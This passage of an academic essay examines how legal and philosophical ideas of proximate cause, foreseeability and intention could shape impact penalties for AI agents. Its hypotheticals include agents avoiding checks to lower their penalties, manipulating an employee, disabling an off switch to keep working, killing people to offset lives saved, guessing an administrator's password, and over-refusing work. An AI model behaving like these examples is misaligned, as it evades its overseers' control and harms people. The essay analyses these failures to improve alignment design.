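Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), tried to explain proximate cause by what comes between the act and the harm. On their account, a later voluntary human act breaks the causal chain. If someone drops a cigarette in the brush and a stranger then pours gasoline on the embers, the stranger caused the fire. A later event also breaks the chain if it is abnormal enough.

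Hart and Honoré's account has trouble explaining cases of medical negligence. In *Thompson v. Fox*, a driver ran someone over and a doctor allegedly treated the fracture badly, but the court held that the doctor's negligence did not relieve the driver of responsibility. Hart and Honoré explained that negligent acts are not voluntary in their sense, because the doctor never intended the harm. Knobe and Shapiro call this explanation forced, since the doctor acted freely, if incompetently.

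Wright treats the limits on responsibility as defences, and Pisano and colleagues built their program on his account. The program treats every cause-in-fact as legally relevant unless one of three exceptions applies.

| Limit | When the presumption fails | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-worse-off | The harm would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct | *Kingston* (1927): a railway's negligent fire merged with one of unknown origin, and either was enough to destroy the property | The railway would escape liability by proving that the other fire was natural |
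| Superseding cause | Another but-for cause came later and was highly unexpected | *Watson* (1910): a railroad spilled gasoline, and three hours later a man's match set off the vapour | The railroad would escape liability if the man acted maliciously |
| Risk playout | The harm was not the playing out of a foreseeable risk that made the conduct wrongful | *Berry* (1899): a tree fell on a speeding driver, who was there at that moment only because of his speed | The speeding was not a legally relevant cause |

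*R v Jordan* (1956) is another example of a superseding cause. Jordan stabbed a man, and the wounds were healing well when the hospital gave the man an antibiotic he could not tolerate. The drug killed him, and Jordan escaped liability for the death.

Under another rule, however, defendants must take their victims as they find them, even if this makes them liable for unforeseeable harm. If someone throws a punch that would normally leave a bruise, and the victim has haemophilia and bleeds to death, the attacker is liable for the death although nobody could have foreseen it. The program's rule for risk playout is similar. It excludes an unforeseeable effect by default but includes it if it happened while a foreseeable risk was playing out.

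Under the victim rule, a penalty would use foreseeability to decide whether an effect counts, but not how much it counts. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that looks like a duplicate but holds the only copy of someone's thesis. Data loss is a foreseeable kind of harm from deleting folders, so the agent would lose points for the whole thesis, not just for an average folder.

The other limits are harder to carry over. Pisano and colleagues' code for the no-worse-off rule requires only that some other non-tortious cause exists, not that this cause would have been enough by itself. An ordinary breeze that helps to spread a fire meets that condition, so a designer who copied the rule would exempt almost every fire. The designer could easily add the missing condition, but would still have to decide which causes are non-tortious. In the case of the two archives, B's readiness to step in would excuse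 A only if it would not have been wrong for B to delete archive 1. The program takes that judgment as an input, along with facts such as which events were unexpected and which harms fall within the playing out of a risk.

The no-worse-off limit is also a minority rule. According to Knobe and Shapiro, most American courts allow a negligent fire-setter to be held liable even when a fire that was no one's fault would have done the same damage.

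### Gaining by not knowing

An agent that loses points only for effects it foresees may score higher by not finding out what its actions will do. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and finds a folder that a colleague still needs with probability 0.3. Deleting the folder earns it 10 points. Looking inside first loses it 1 point and shows whether the colleague needs the folder. Deleting a needed folder loses it 20 points, but only if the agent thought it more likely than not that someone needed it.

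An agent that deletes the folder without checking whether anyone needs it scores 10. An agent that checks scores 9 if nobody needs the folder and −1 if someone does, because it then leaves the folder alone. The agent that checks scores 6 on average, so the scoring rewards not checking.

Courts deal with this by using an objective standard, which asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. As Abungu explains, this covers what the defendant should have known as well as what they did know. Pisano and colleagues contrast this standard with a formal definition of blame by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which relies on the person's own beliefs. If the agent loses 20 points whenever a careful agent would have looked and found out, deleting without looking scores 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average, and looking still scores 6.

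A simpler repair for this example is to replace the "more likely than not" cut-off, which causes the problem, with a penalty of 20 points multiplied by the agent's own estimate of the risk. Deleting without looking then also scores 4. But this works only if the agent honestly estimates the risk at 0.3. An agent that has never considered the colleague, or that has learned to make low estimates, would still gain by deleting without looking, so the objective standard is necessary in those cases.

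A defendant also cannot avoid liability by arguing that they did not foresee the details of the harm. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed others to the same range of dangers. The general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and *Palsgraf* requires the victim to be within the zone of danger, but the defendant doesn't need to know who the victim will be.

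A penalty based on foreseeability requires designers to model the reasonable agent. In practice, the model would be a second predictor that estimates the effects of each action after a proper search. If this predictor is weaker than the agent being penalized, that agent can exploit effects that the predictor misses. The penalty should therefore cover effects that either of them foresees, as negligence law does, though that requires a way to find out what the agent expects.

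### Whose foresight counts

Lawyers now debate a version of this problem for harm that AI systems do to people. Yavar Bathaee suggested in 2018 that foreseeability may fail altogether here, because it is hard to expect a reasonable person to predict what a system will do if even its builders cannot.

Abungu rejects this. Developers choose designs that perform well and are hard to interpret, and he thinks it would be unfair to let them avoid liability because of unpredictability they engineered. He wants judges to treat injuries caused by autonomous agents through misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. That would settle whether a developer owed a duty of care. Juries would still decide, on the facts of each case, whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury.

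Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, agrees that the burden belongs with developers but argues from what users and developers can each know. Users expect a machine that speaks fluently to behave like a person who speaks that well. They cannot guess at faults like that of an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves but was detecting snow. Developers could learn a lot through testing, but they have little incentive to test because the results may be used against them. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and let developers rebut such presumptions by publishing thorough test results, including independent tests of the system as people actually use it.

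Under Rane's proposal, a developer's careful testing and disclosure can change the starting point, whereas under Abungu's the duty exists regardless, and diligence matters when the jury decides whether the developer was careless.

Rane's point about incentives also applies to impact penalties, because an agent that controls the search for consequences should not gain by skipping it. Abungu's categories apply less well, because they are meant to decide whether a developer can be sued, whereas a penalty has to rank an agent's options. Knowing that agents sometimes injure people does not help with that ranking, since such injuries are equally foreseeable whichever option the agent picks. The penalty therefore needs a forecast for each action.

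### Effects that run through other people

Many consequences of a task depend on what other people decide. For example, owners of pink cars may have them repainted, and a hospital may close its cancer ward. An impact penalty that followed Hart and Honoré's principle could exclude such reactions, since a free human choice would end the agent's responsibility. But it would also reward manipulation, because an agent could talk an employee into wiping a server and incur no penalty if the employee did it freely.

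Courts avoid this by attaching conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if the person acted voluntarily, without coercion, as a responsible adult and independently of any motive the defendant supplied. The person must also have been seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. An employee who wipes the server because the agent persuaded, paid, threatened or tricked her does not meet these conditions. Under an old maxim, it is also true that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it.

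An intervening crime also often leaves the chain of causation intact if it was foreseeable. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train conductor forgot to stop at a station and let an eighteen-year-old woman off half a mile away at night. Two men raped her as she walked back. The court held the railroad liable because its negligence lay in exposing her to that danger. Courts are not consistent, however. A city that left a dangerous hole in a street has escaped liability when someone deliberately pushed a passer-by into it. *Prosser and Keeton*, the standard American treatise on torts, suggests that a defendant might escape liability in such cases even if it had anticipated the crime.

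A designer can adopt the stricter rule, under which an intervention that the agent intended or foresaw never breaks the chain of causation. Courts hesitate to do this partly because it is unfair to make people guard against every crime that others might commit. This concern about fairness carries little weight for a machine, but an agent penalized for all foreseeable misuse may refuse a lot of useful work.

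The legal conditions still do not separate honest advice from manipulation. If an agent truthfully reports that a server is infected and the employee wipes it, the agent supplied her motive just as surely as if it had lied. The conditions also exempt less than the designer might have expected. They exempt the agent from responsibility for what the malicious stranger does with the match, but an owner who repaints a pink car has done nothing wrong, so her act doesn't break the causal chain and the agent remains responsible for it.

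### Whether proximate cause depends on norms

Legal formalists hold that proximate cause is a plain fact. If they are right, a designer could in principle program it without supplying any values. Legal realists hold that judges decide who ought to pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause, which would leave no separate causal fact to program. Knobe and Shapiro (2021) defend a position between the two. They think people first judge whether an act violated a norm, that this judgment affects how much they see the act as a cause, and that the causal judgment then supports a verdict on liability.

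Their evidence comes partly from psychology experiments. In one, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving none, so the receptionist cannot write down an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem, and both were common in that office, but participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

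A realist could reply that participants just wanted to blame the professor, but another experiment makes that less likely. In it, a woman buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband gets the right half. Participants thought she did less to bring about the complete pair if he had stolen his half than if he had bought it, even though nobody deserves blame for owning a pair of bookends.

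Knobe and Shapiro explain these results with a formula from the philosopher Thomas Icard and colleagues. When people wonder whether C caused an outcome, they sometimes imagine that C had not happened and check whether it was necessary. At other times they keep C fixed, vary the rest, and check whether it was sufficient. The more normal C is, the less often they imagine it away. If p is the probability that they imagine C happening, then

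causal strength of C = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.9 for the assistant's permitted act and 0.3 for the professor's forbidden one. Each act was necessary, so its necessity is 1. Each was sufficient only if the other person also took a pen, so its sufficiency equals the p of the other person's act. The professor scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the assistant scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. If both had permission, each would score 0.91.

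The formula also predicts, surprisingly, that breaking a rule should make someone look like *less* of a cause when either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome. Neither act is then necessary, so the strength of each is just its p. Researchers tested this with a story in which a motion detector goes off if at least one person enters a room. Suzy had orders to be there at nine, and both she and Billy arrived. Participants saw Billy as less of a cause when he had orders to stay away than when he was allowed in. This result is hard to explain by a wish to blame him.

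Knobe and Shapiro then compared the model with the cases in *Prosser and Keeton*, which they chose because its authors are realists and so had not picked cases to support the model. When both acts are needed for the harm, the model implies that a later act replaces the defendant's as the cause only if it is more abnormal. Many of the cases fit this prediction. A doctor's ordinary carelessness does not relieve the driver who injured the patient of liability, but a nurse who knowingly gives a lethal dose of morphine does.

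Other cases don't fit the model. In *Hines*, the railroad remained liable even though the crime was far worse than the conductor's mistake. Knobe and Shapiro propose an exception for defendants who had a duty to protect against that very crime, but acknowledge that no study has tested whether ordinary judgments work this way. They attribute the rulings in cases of pure coincidence to policy. Courts have ruled both ways when fires merged and only one was wrongful, and the model can fit either ruling depending on how "taking over" is defined. Knobe and Shapiro also judged for themselves which act in each case was more abnormal, and they already knew the verdicts. The evidence from these cases that courts follow the model is therefore weaker than the experimental evidence that norms affect ordinary judgments of cause.

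If they are even roughly right, a designer who uses proximate cause must also supply norms. This is less demanding than giving a full account of human values, since rules about who may take the pens are easier to write down or learn than a theory of what makes life go well. But a machine could not learn these norms just by counting what people usually do. When researchers asked people what a normal amount of television to watch in a day was, they gave a figure between what they thought average and what they thought ideal.

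### The goal is a proximate effect too

The tests for proximate cause exclude remote and freakish effects, but a task's intended result is neither. If an agent cures patients who would otherwise have died of cancer, their survival is foreseeable and intended, and no unexpected event comes between it and the cure. A penalty that counts every change the agent proximately causes would therefore count their survival in full.

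On the four standard test cases, the legal tests give the right answer only when the impact should be rated high. A radioactive leak is a foreseeable result of shutting down a nuclear plant badly, and the spread of the replicating paint is foreseeable to anyone who knows what the paint is made of. But it is just as foreseeable that owners will notice their pink cars and that a cure will raise the population. An agent that cures cancer therefore still has a reason to offset the deaths it prevented. Intention doesn't help either, because in tort law it extends responsibility to results that would otherwise be too remote.

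Tort law does not need an exemption for goals because proximate cause is only one of its requirements. Pisano and colleagues list the others, including a wrongful act, a resulting harm and the absence of an excuse such as self-defence. A doctor who cures a patient is a proximate cause of the recovery, but the recovery is not a harm, so there are no grounds to sue. By the time a court considers how remote an effect is, it already has a harm and an allegation of wrongdoing. An impact penalty starts with every change in the world, good or bad, and has no such filter.

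To apply the scope-of-risk test, a court has to know which risks made the conduct wrongful. A designer could try reversing the test, so that the penalty exempts whatever results from the benefits that made the task worth setting. The exemption would cover the surviving patients and probably the larger population. But somebody would first have to list those benefits for the agent.

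## The view that intention draws the line

Under the tests from tort law, a cured patient's survival counts fully toward the penalty because it is neither remote nor unforeseen. A designer could instead exempt the effects an agent intends. An agent that sets out to cure cancer intends patients to survive and only expects hospitals to earn less, so the penalty would cover the lost income but not the survival. The simplest version of this rule penalizes every effect the agent foresees except those it intends, whether as goals or as means.

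Since the Middle Ages, philosophers have argued about the difference between intending a consequence and foreseeing it, mostly to decide when someone may cause harm while pursuing something good.

### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own lives and not to kill. Even then, Aquinas thought the act unlawful if they used more violence than they needed.

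Joseph Mangan's version from 1949 has four conditions, and an action has to meet all of them:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

The usual example is two bombers who expect to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the civilians dead because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. The terror bomber violates the second and third conditions. The tactical bomber meets both, so his raid is permissible if the target is important enough. A penalty that compares only outcomes or forecasts could not distinguish the two raids, because the deaths are equally numerous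 and equally certain.

### Three marks of an intended effect

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, used a similar pair of cases in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) to explain what intending an effect means, whether or not the effect is bad. He was building on Elizabeth Anscombe's descriptions of terror bombing in the Second World War and on similar cases from Jonathan Bennett, according to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. In Bratman's version, the civilians are children in a school next to a munitions factory.

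Bratman found three marks of an intended effect. First, the person reasons about how to bring it about. The terror bomber has to work out which bombs will kill the children and when the school will be full, but the bomber who wants the factory destroyed doesn't. Second, the person rules out plans that conflict with the effect. If moving some troops would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school, the terror bomber has to leave the troops where they are, but the other bomber can move them. Third, the person adjusts if the effect fails to occur. If the children survive, the terror bomber will look for another way to kill them, but the other bomber won't, as long as the factory is destroyed.

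These marks describe how someone plans, so they apply to good effects as well as bad ones, and in principle to machines. Suppose a software agent has to speed up a slow server. It could switch off the server's activity log because writing the log uses capacity, or it could restart the server, which would interrupt the log for a minute. Either way, the agent foresees a gap in the log. If another program then switched the log back on early, an agent that had switched it off to free capacity would switch it off again, while an agent that had only restarted the server would leave it running.

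On the standard test cases, the marks of intention exempt less than a designer would like. An agent curing cancer intends its patients' survival, because it works out how to keep them alive and tries another drug if one fails. But it will not try anything else if the world's population fails to rise, and an agent painting cars pink will not try anything else if the owners fail to notice the colour. These effects are merely foreseen, so the agents lose points for them, although they ought to count as low impact. If the second agent chose self-replicating paint because it reaches every car quickly, the copying that covers the cars is a means and is exempt, but the copying that continues afterwards is a side effect.

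### Whether the difference matters morally

The case for the doctrine rests largely on pairs of examples that seem to differ only in what the person intends. Philippa Foot described some of them in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one, a hospital has just enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people would give it to the five. Yet almost nobody thinks that doctors may kill one person to obtain organs or a serum that would save five others. In both cases one person dies and five live, but according to the doctrine, only the doctors in the second case aim at someone's death.

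Foot herself came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The staff would not intend the sixth patient's death, but making the gas still seems wrong.

Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason for the doctrine in 1989. He distinguished direct agency, in which someone deliberately involves the victims to further a purpose, from cases where the victims play no useful part. The terror bomber needs the children for his plan, while the bomber who targets the factory would do just as well if the school were empty. Quinn thought that people have a special complaint when someone uses them for a purpose they have not agreed to serve. On his account, the victims' involvement must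 be useful for the harm to count as direct agency, but the harm itself need not be. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine include an absolute prohibition, which Quinn replaced with the requirement that harm through direct agency have a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm caused indirectly.

Quinn's account makes some familiar applications of the doctrine harder to explain. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as a shield, which is a form of direct agency. Yet defenders of the doctrine usually want to say that he merely foresees his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shelly Kagan's point that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that this person intended the harm.

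Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that the doctrine has people examine their own intentions when they should examine the situation they are in. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to reply that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about those by examining his intentions.

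T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that philosophers had confused whether an action is permissible with whether the person decided on it in the right way. On this view, the terror bomber's reasoning reveals something terrible about him, but his raid is wrong because he doesn't expect it to bring the kind of military advantage needed to justify deadly force in war, such as the destruction of a weapons factory. If destroying the factory would justify a raid, the raid remains permissible even when the pilot hopes to terrorize the town.

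An impact penalty does roughly the same job as Thomson's adviser, because it scores options before the agent acts. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the agent's purpose should not in itself change the score. However, Scanlon accepted that intentions can matter indirectly, because they help predict what someone will do next. This also applies to machines, since an agent that wants the log switched off will keep switching it off, unlike one that restarted the server. A designer can therefore care about an agent's intentions without taking a position on the doctrine.

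### The ladder of culpability

Criminal courts also distinguish between intended and foreseen harm, but they use more than two categories. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute that many American states have adapted, ranks four states of mind. The table illustrates them with an invented example in which a landlord burns down a building he owns, killing a tenant.

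| State of mind | Test for a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | He starts the fire to kill the tenant |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He wants the insurance money and knows that the tenant is asleep inside |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He wants the money and knows that the tenant may well be at home |
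| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | He never considers whether anyone is inside |

Proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a law does not specify a state of mind, proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough. So by default, someone who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk of causing a side effect is as guilty of the offence as someone who aimed to cause it.

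The difference matters more for the gravest crimes. In England and Wales, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, while the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) lists killing by knowingly risking death or serious harm as a form of manslaughter. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) provisionally proposes dividing murder into first and second degree. Someone who stabs a victim repeatedly in order to kill would be guilty of first-degree murder, the only degree to carry a mandatory life sentence. Someone who stabs a victim in the hand, intending serious injury, would be guilty of second-degree murder if the victim died.

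As with proximate cause, these rules apply only once a court has identified a harm.

### Virtually certain side effects

Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers. If intention covered only goals and means, he could say that their deaths were a side effect. English courts close this gap by treating a virtually certain result as if the person had intended it, even if he did not want it. This is called oblique intention.

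The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the intention for murder if the man had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The Law Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge's phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result." Under the ruling, when a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may find the intention for murder only if one of those results was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

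The threshold had moved several times before that. In *Hyam*, a woman burned down the house of a rival in love and killed the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for her to know that death or serious injury was highly probable, and the House of Lords upheld her murder conviction in the 1970s. Lord Steyn acknowledged that the stricter test may let some terrorists escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain.

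*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes two refinements. Suppose the bomb on the aircraft works only one time in ten. The deaths are far from certain, but they are certain if the bomber succeeds. A 1993 Law Commission definition therefore counts a result as intended when the person knew that, if his purpose succeeded, the result would occur in the ordinary course of events. The legal scholar J. C. Smith added an exception for people whose purpose is to prevent the kind of result they cause. A father who throws his child from a burning house knows that the fall will cause serious injury, but his purpose is to save the child from something worse.

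The American *Model Penal Code* reaches a similar result with different definitions. Under the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so the deaths on the aircraft are not intentional, but the bomber causes them knowingly, which is the next most serious state of mind. Under either system, he cannot excuse the deaths by calling them a side effect. In a related complaint about AI research, Ashton argues in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022) that engineers tacitly lower responsibility for a harm when they label it a side effect, because the label implies that nobody intended it.

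### An exemption where the doctrine has a prohibition

Under the doctrine of double effect, intending a harm makes it harder to justify, and in criminal law, intent can make the offence more serious but not less. An impact penalty that exempts intended effects does the reverse, because it penalises a harm only when the harm is unintended.

Suppose a robot is painting cars pink and expects the staff to switch it off at six, before it has finished. It disables its off switch so that it can carry on, and it drips some paint on the floor. A penalty that covers only side effects would take points off for the drips but not for disabling the switch, which is a means to finishing the job. Anyone worried about powerful machines would want roughly the opposite. Exempting means would also excuse the coding agent that emptied a user's file so that a second run of its script would have nothing to append.

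Exempting intended effects also makes the cancer case worse. The patients' survival is exempt, but the fall in the death rate is only foreseen, so an agent penalized for changing the death rate still gains by killing as many other people as it saved. Counting every person separately in the penalty would ordinarily cancel that gain. But this agent kills to hold the death rate steady, plans the killings, and would try again if one failed. By Bratman's criteria it intends the killings, so they are exempt too.

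A designer could limit the exemption to means that serve the task, which would exclude these killings because they serve only to reduce the penalty. Disabling the off switch would still be exempt, because it helps the robot paint more cars.

Oblique intention is no safer as a basis for exemptions. Suppose the penalty exempts any effect the agent regards as virtually certain, because a court would call it intended. A robot that expects its spray to hit a neighbour's hedge with probability 0.6 then faces an expected penalty of 0.6λ, but it can avoid the penalty by spraying so carelessly that it is sure to hit the hedge. Courts don't create this incentive when they treat virtually certain harm as intended, because the finding counts against the defendant.

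### Whose intention counts

In the bomber cases, one person chooses both the end and the means. When a principal gives a machine a task, the principal chooses the end and the machine chooses many of the means, so there are two sets of intentions to consider. The principal asked for pink cars, so her intention is a reason to exempt their colour. The robot's intention to disable its switch is no reason to exempt anything, because it shows only that the robot would probably disable the switch again if someone repaired it, not that anybody wanted it disabled.

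This division matters most for systems that learn how to do their jobs. Ashton points out that people give such systems an overall objective, but the systems work out how to meet it. Exempting the agent's means from the penalty would therefore exempt choices that no person made.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court had to consider whose state of mind mattered in a dispute over contracts made by trading programs. A programmer had set an extreme price, about 250 times the going rate, for his market-making program to use when it had no market data. Nine months later, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left the program without market data, and it traded at that price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known and intended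 when he wrote it. The court found no proof that he had designed the program to exploit such mistakes, and it rejected the exchange's argument. Ashton notes a commentator's suggestion that for systems that learn, courts could instead adapt the rules on human agents and their principals.

Courts do not excuse a means because it serves a good end. In a 1960 English case, a man trying to expose corruption offered a mayor a bribe. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his reasons. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a purpose still counts if it depends on a condition, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. By analogy, a robot that plans to disable its switch only if someone reaches for it already has the purpose of disabling it.

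A penalty based on intention can also count dangers that a forecast would discount. Ashton borrows an example in which an assassin fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. If he does hit the victim, he intended to, however unlikely the hit was. A penalty based on forecasts would be tiny for an agent that tries to guess an administrator's password, because the attempt has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of success. A penalty that looks for intended means can count the attempt in full. This helps a designer because an agent that makes one such attempt may make thousands.

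A penalty along these lines would exempt the goal that the principal set and give the agent's means a separate weight, κ (kappa):

reward = task reward − λ × side effects − κ × means

In one invented task, the kitchen robot breaks three eggs as a means to a 10-point omelette, so κ has to be below about 3.3 to allow this. In another, the painting robot earns 5 extra points if it disables its switch and finishes the cars. The switch counts as one changed object, so κ has to be above 5 to stop the robot from disabling it. Breaking eggs and disabling a switch are both means, so the same κ applies to both, and no single value works for both robots.

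The doctrine avoids this problem because it applies only to harms, whereas the penalty also counts harmless effects such as the loss of the eggs. The cook's employer accepts losing the eggs, while nobody agreed to lose the off switch. An observer could not learn this difference by studying the agent's intentions, because it depends on what the principals accept. A designer can use those intentions to decide which effects to examine most closely, but not which to allow.

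### Foreseen harm under the doctrine

An impact penalty that follows the doctrine of double effect in treating intended harm more severely should still penalize foreseen effects. The doctrine doesn't permit causing a harm merely because it was foreseen and not intended, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that reading among the common misinterpretations. A doctor who gives a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may intend only to relieve the pain, but the benefit is far too small to justify the death.

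On the standard test cases, a penalty that ignored foreseen but unintended effects would also miss the dangers that people care about most. If an agent shuts down a nuclear plant and causes a radioactive leak, the leak is neither its goal nor a means to it, so the agent would lose no points however much radioactivity escaped.

The fourth condition, proportionality, already has a counterpart in λ. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people who foresee harming others must also try to reduce the harm, even if they take on more risk or achieve less. The robot that walks around the vase meets this further requirement by taking two extra seconds to avoid breaking it.

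However, λ weighs the value of the task against an amount of change, whereas the doctrine weighs benefits against harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five considerations from the Catholic tradition. A designer could estimate three of them from a model of the world: how far the bad effect depends on the act, how close it is to the act, and how certain it is. The other two, how bad the effect is and how strong the obligation to prevent it is, also require information about values.

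Quinn's version is the easiest to turn into a penalty. Quinn asked only for a larger benefit to justify harm through direct agency, whereas a strict prohibition on intended harm would need an infinite weight. A designer could express Quinn's requirement by setting κ higher than λ for harmful means and keeping λ above zero, but someone would still have to identify the harmful means.

### The chairman experiments

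Instead of defining intention, a designer could ask people which of an agent's effects were intentional and train a classifier on their answers. This would work only if the answers were free of the value judgments that the penalty was meant to avoid.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two versions of a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one version, the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the expected results. Among people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Among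 those who read about the benefit, 77% said he had *not* helped it intentionally.

To check that the result was not specific to companies, Knobe gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Those who assigned more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional.

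Later researchers have mostly found the same pattern. Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2* (2018). FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives their effect size as 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026), Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those who read about the benefit.

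The strength of the effect varied between groups. Using a statistical model, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues predicted the smallest gap for religiously affiliated men who were first-generation immigrants and had young children, of whom 71.2% would call the harm intentional and 42.9% the benefit. For German-born women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation, the predicted figures were 96.6% and 1.3%. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory.

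Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read 16 scenarios. Only 26 students read each scenario, but that would have been enough to show a gap as large as the German one. The effect may therefore depend on the scenario or the population, though it is very strong for the original story in the places where researchers have tested it most.

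Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe and others think moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think people read more into the chairman's attitude when he accepts a harm, or that they mistakenly call the harm intentional because they want to blame him. Whichever explanation is right, a penalty that exempted the effects most people call intentional would exempt the chairman's damage to the environment and penalize his improvement of it.

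The experiments do not show that every notion of intention depends on values. Participants judged whether the chairman acted "intentionally", and Bratman held that people can sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. The chairman intends neither the harm nor the benefit by Bratman's three marks. He doesn't work out how to affect the environment, doesn't reject plans that would leave it unchanged, and wouldn't try again if it stayed the same. A designer who wants the same answer in both stories has to define intention by the role an effect plays in the agent's plan.

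## Definitions of intention in causal models

A causal model is a set of variables joined by equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. In a model of a fire, one variable might record whether someone strikes a match and another whether a garage burns. An intervention fixes one variable from outside the model, and a programmer can use the equations to work out how the others would respond. Researchers have used interventions to define the role an effect plays in an agent's plan, so that a program could in principle list what the agent intends.

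### Guaranteeing an outcome

The usual test of whether an agent intends an outcome is to suppose the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then check whether the agent still has a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would not water them if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

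In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The example has no numbers, but suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the fire costs him 10.

| Invented case | Value to Bob of burning the garage | Value to Bob of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 90 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payout whatever he does | 90 | 100 |
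| Alice loses her car whatever he does | 90 | 0 |

If the payout is guaranteed, Bob does at least as well by leaving the garage alone, so he intends the payout. If the loss of the car is guaranteed, he still does better by lighting the fire, so the loss is a side effect. The loss is still a side effect if Bob feels sorry for Alice. If he values her loss at −5, burning the garage is worth 85, and doing nothing while she loses the car anyway is worth −5.

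The test also counts means as intended. Suppose the cost of 10 is the value of the garage. If the garage were going to burn down anyway, Bob would end up with 90 without striking a match, the same amount he gets by striking one. He therefore intends the garage to burn, even though he would rather keep it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already put this idea into symbols. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a, meaning the value of its possible results to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. Write EU(b; Y as under a) for the expected utility of doing b instead, while an intervention gives the variables in the set Y the values they would have had under a. An agent that does a intends to affect a variable X if some set Y contains X and, for at least one alternative action b,

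EU(a) ≤ EU(b; Y as under a)

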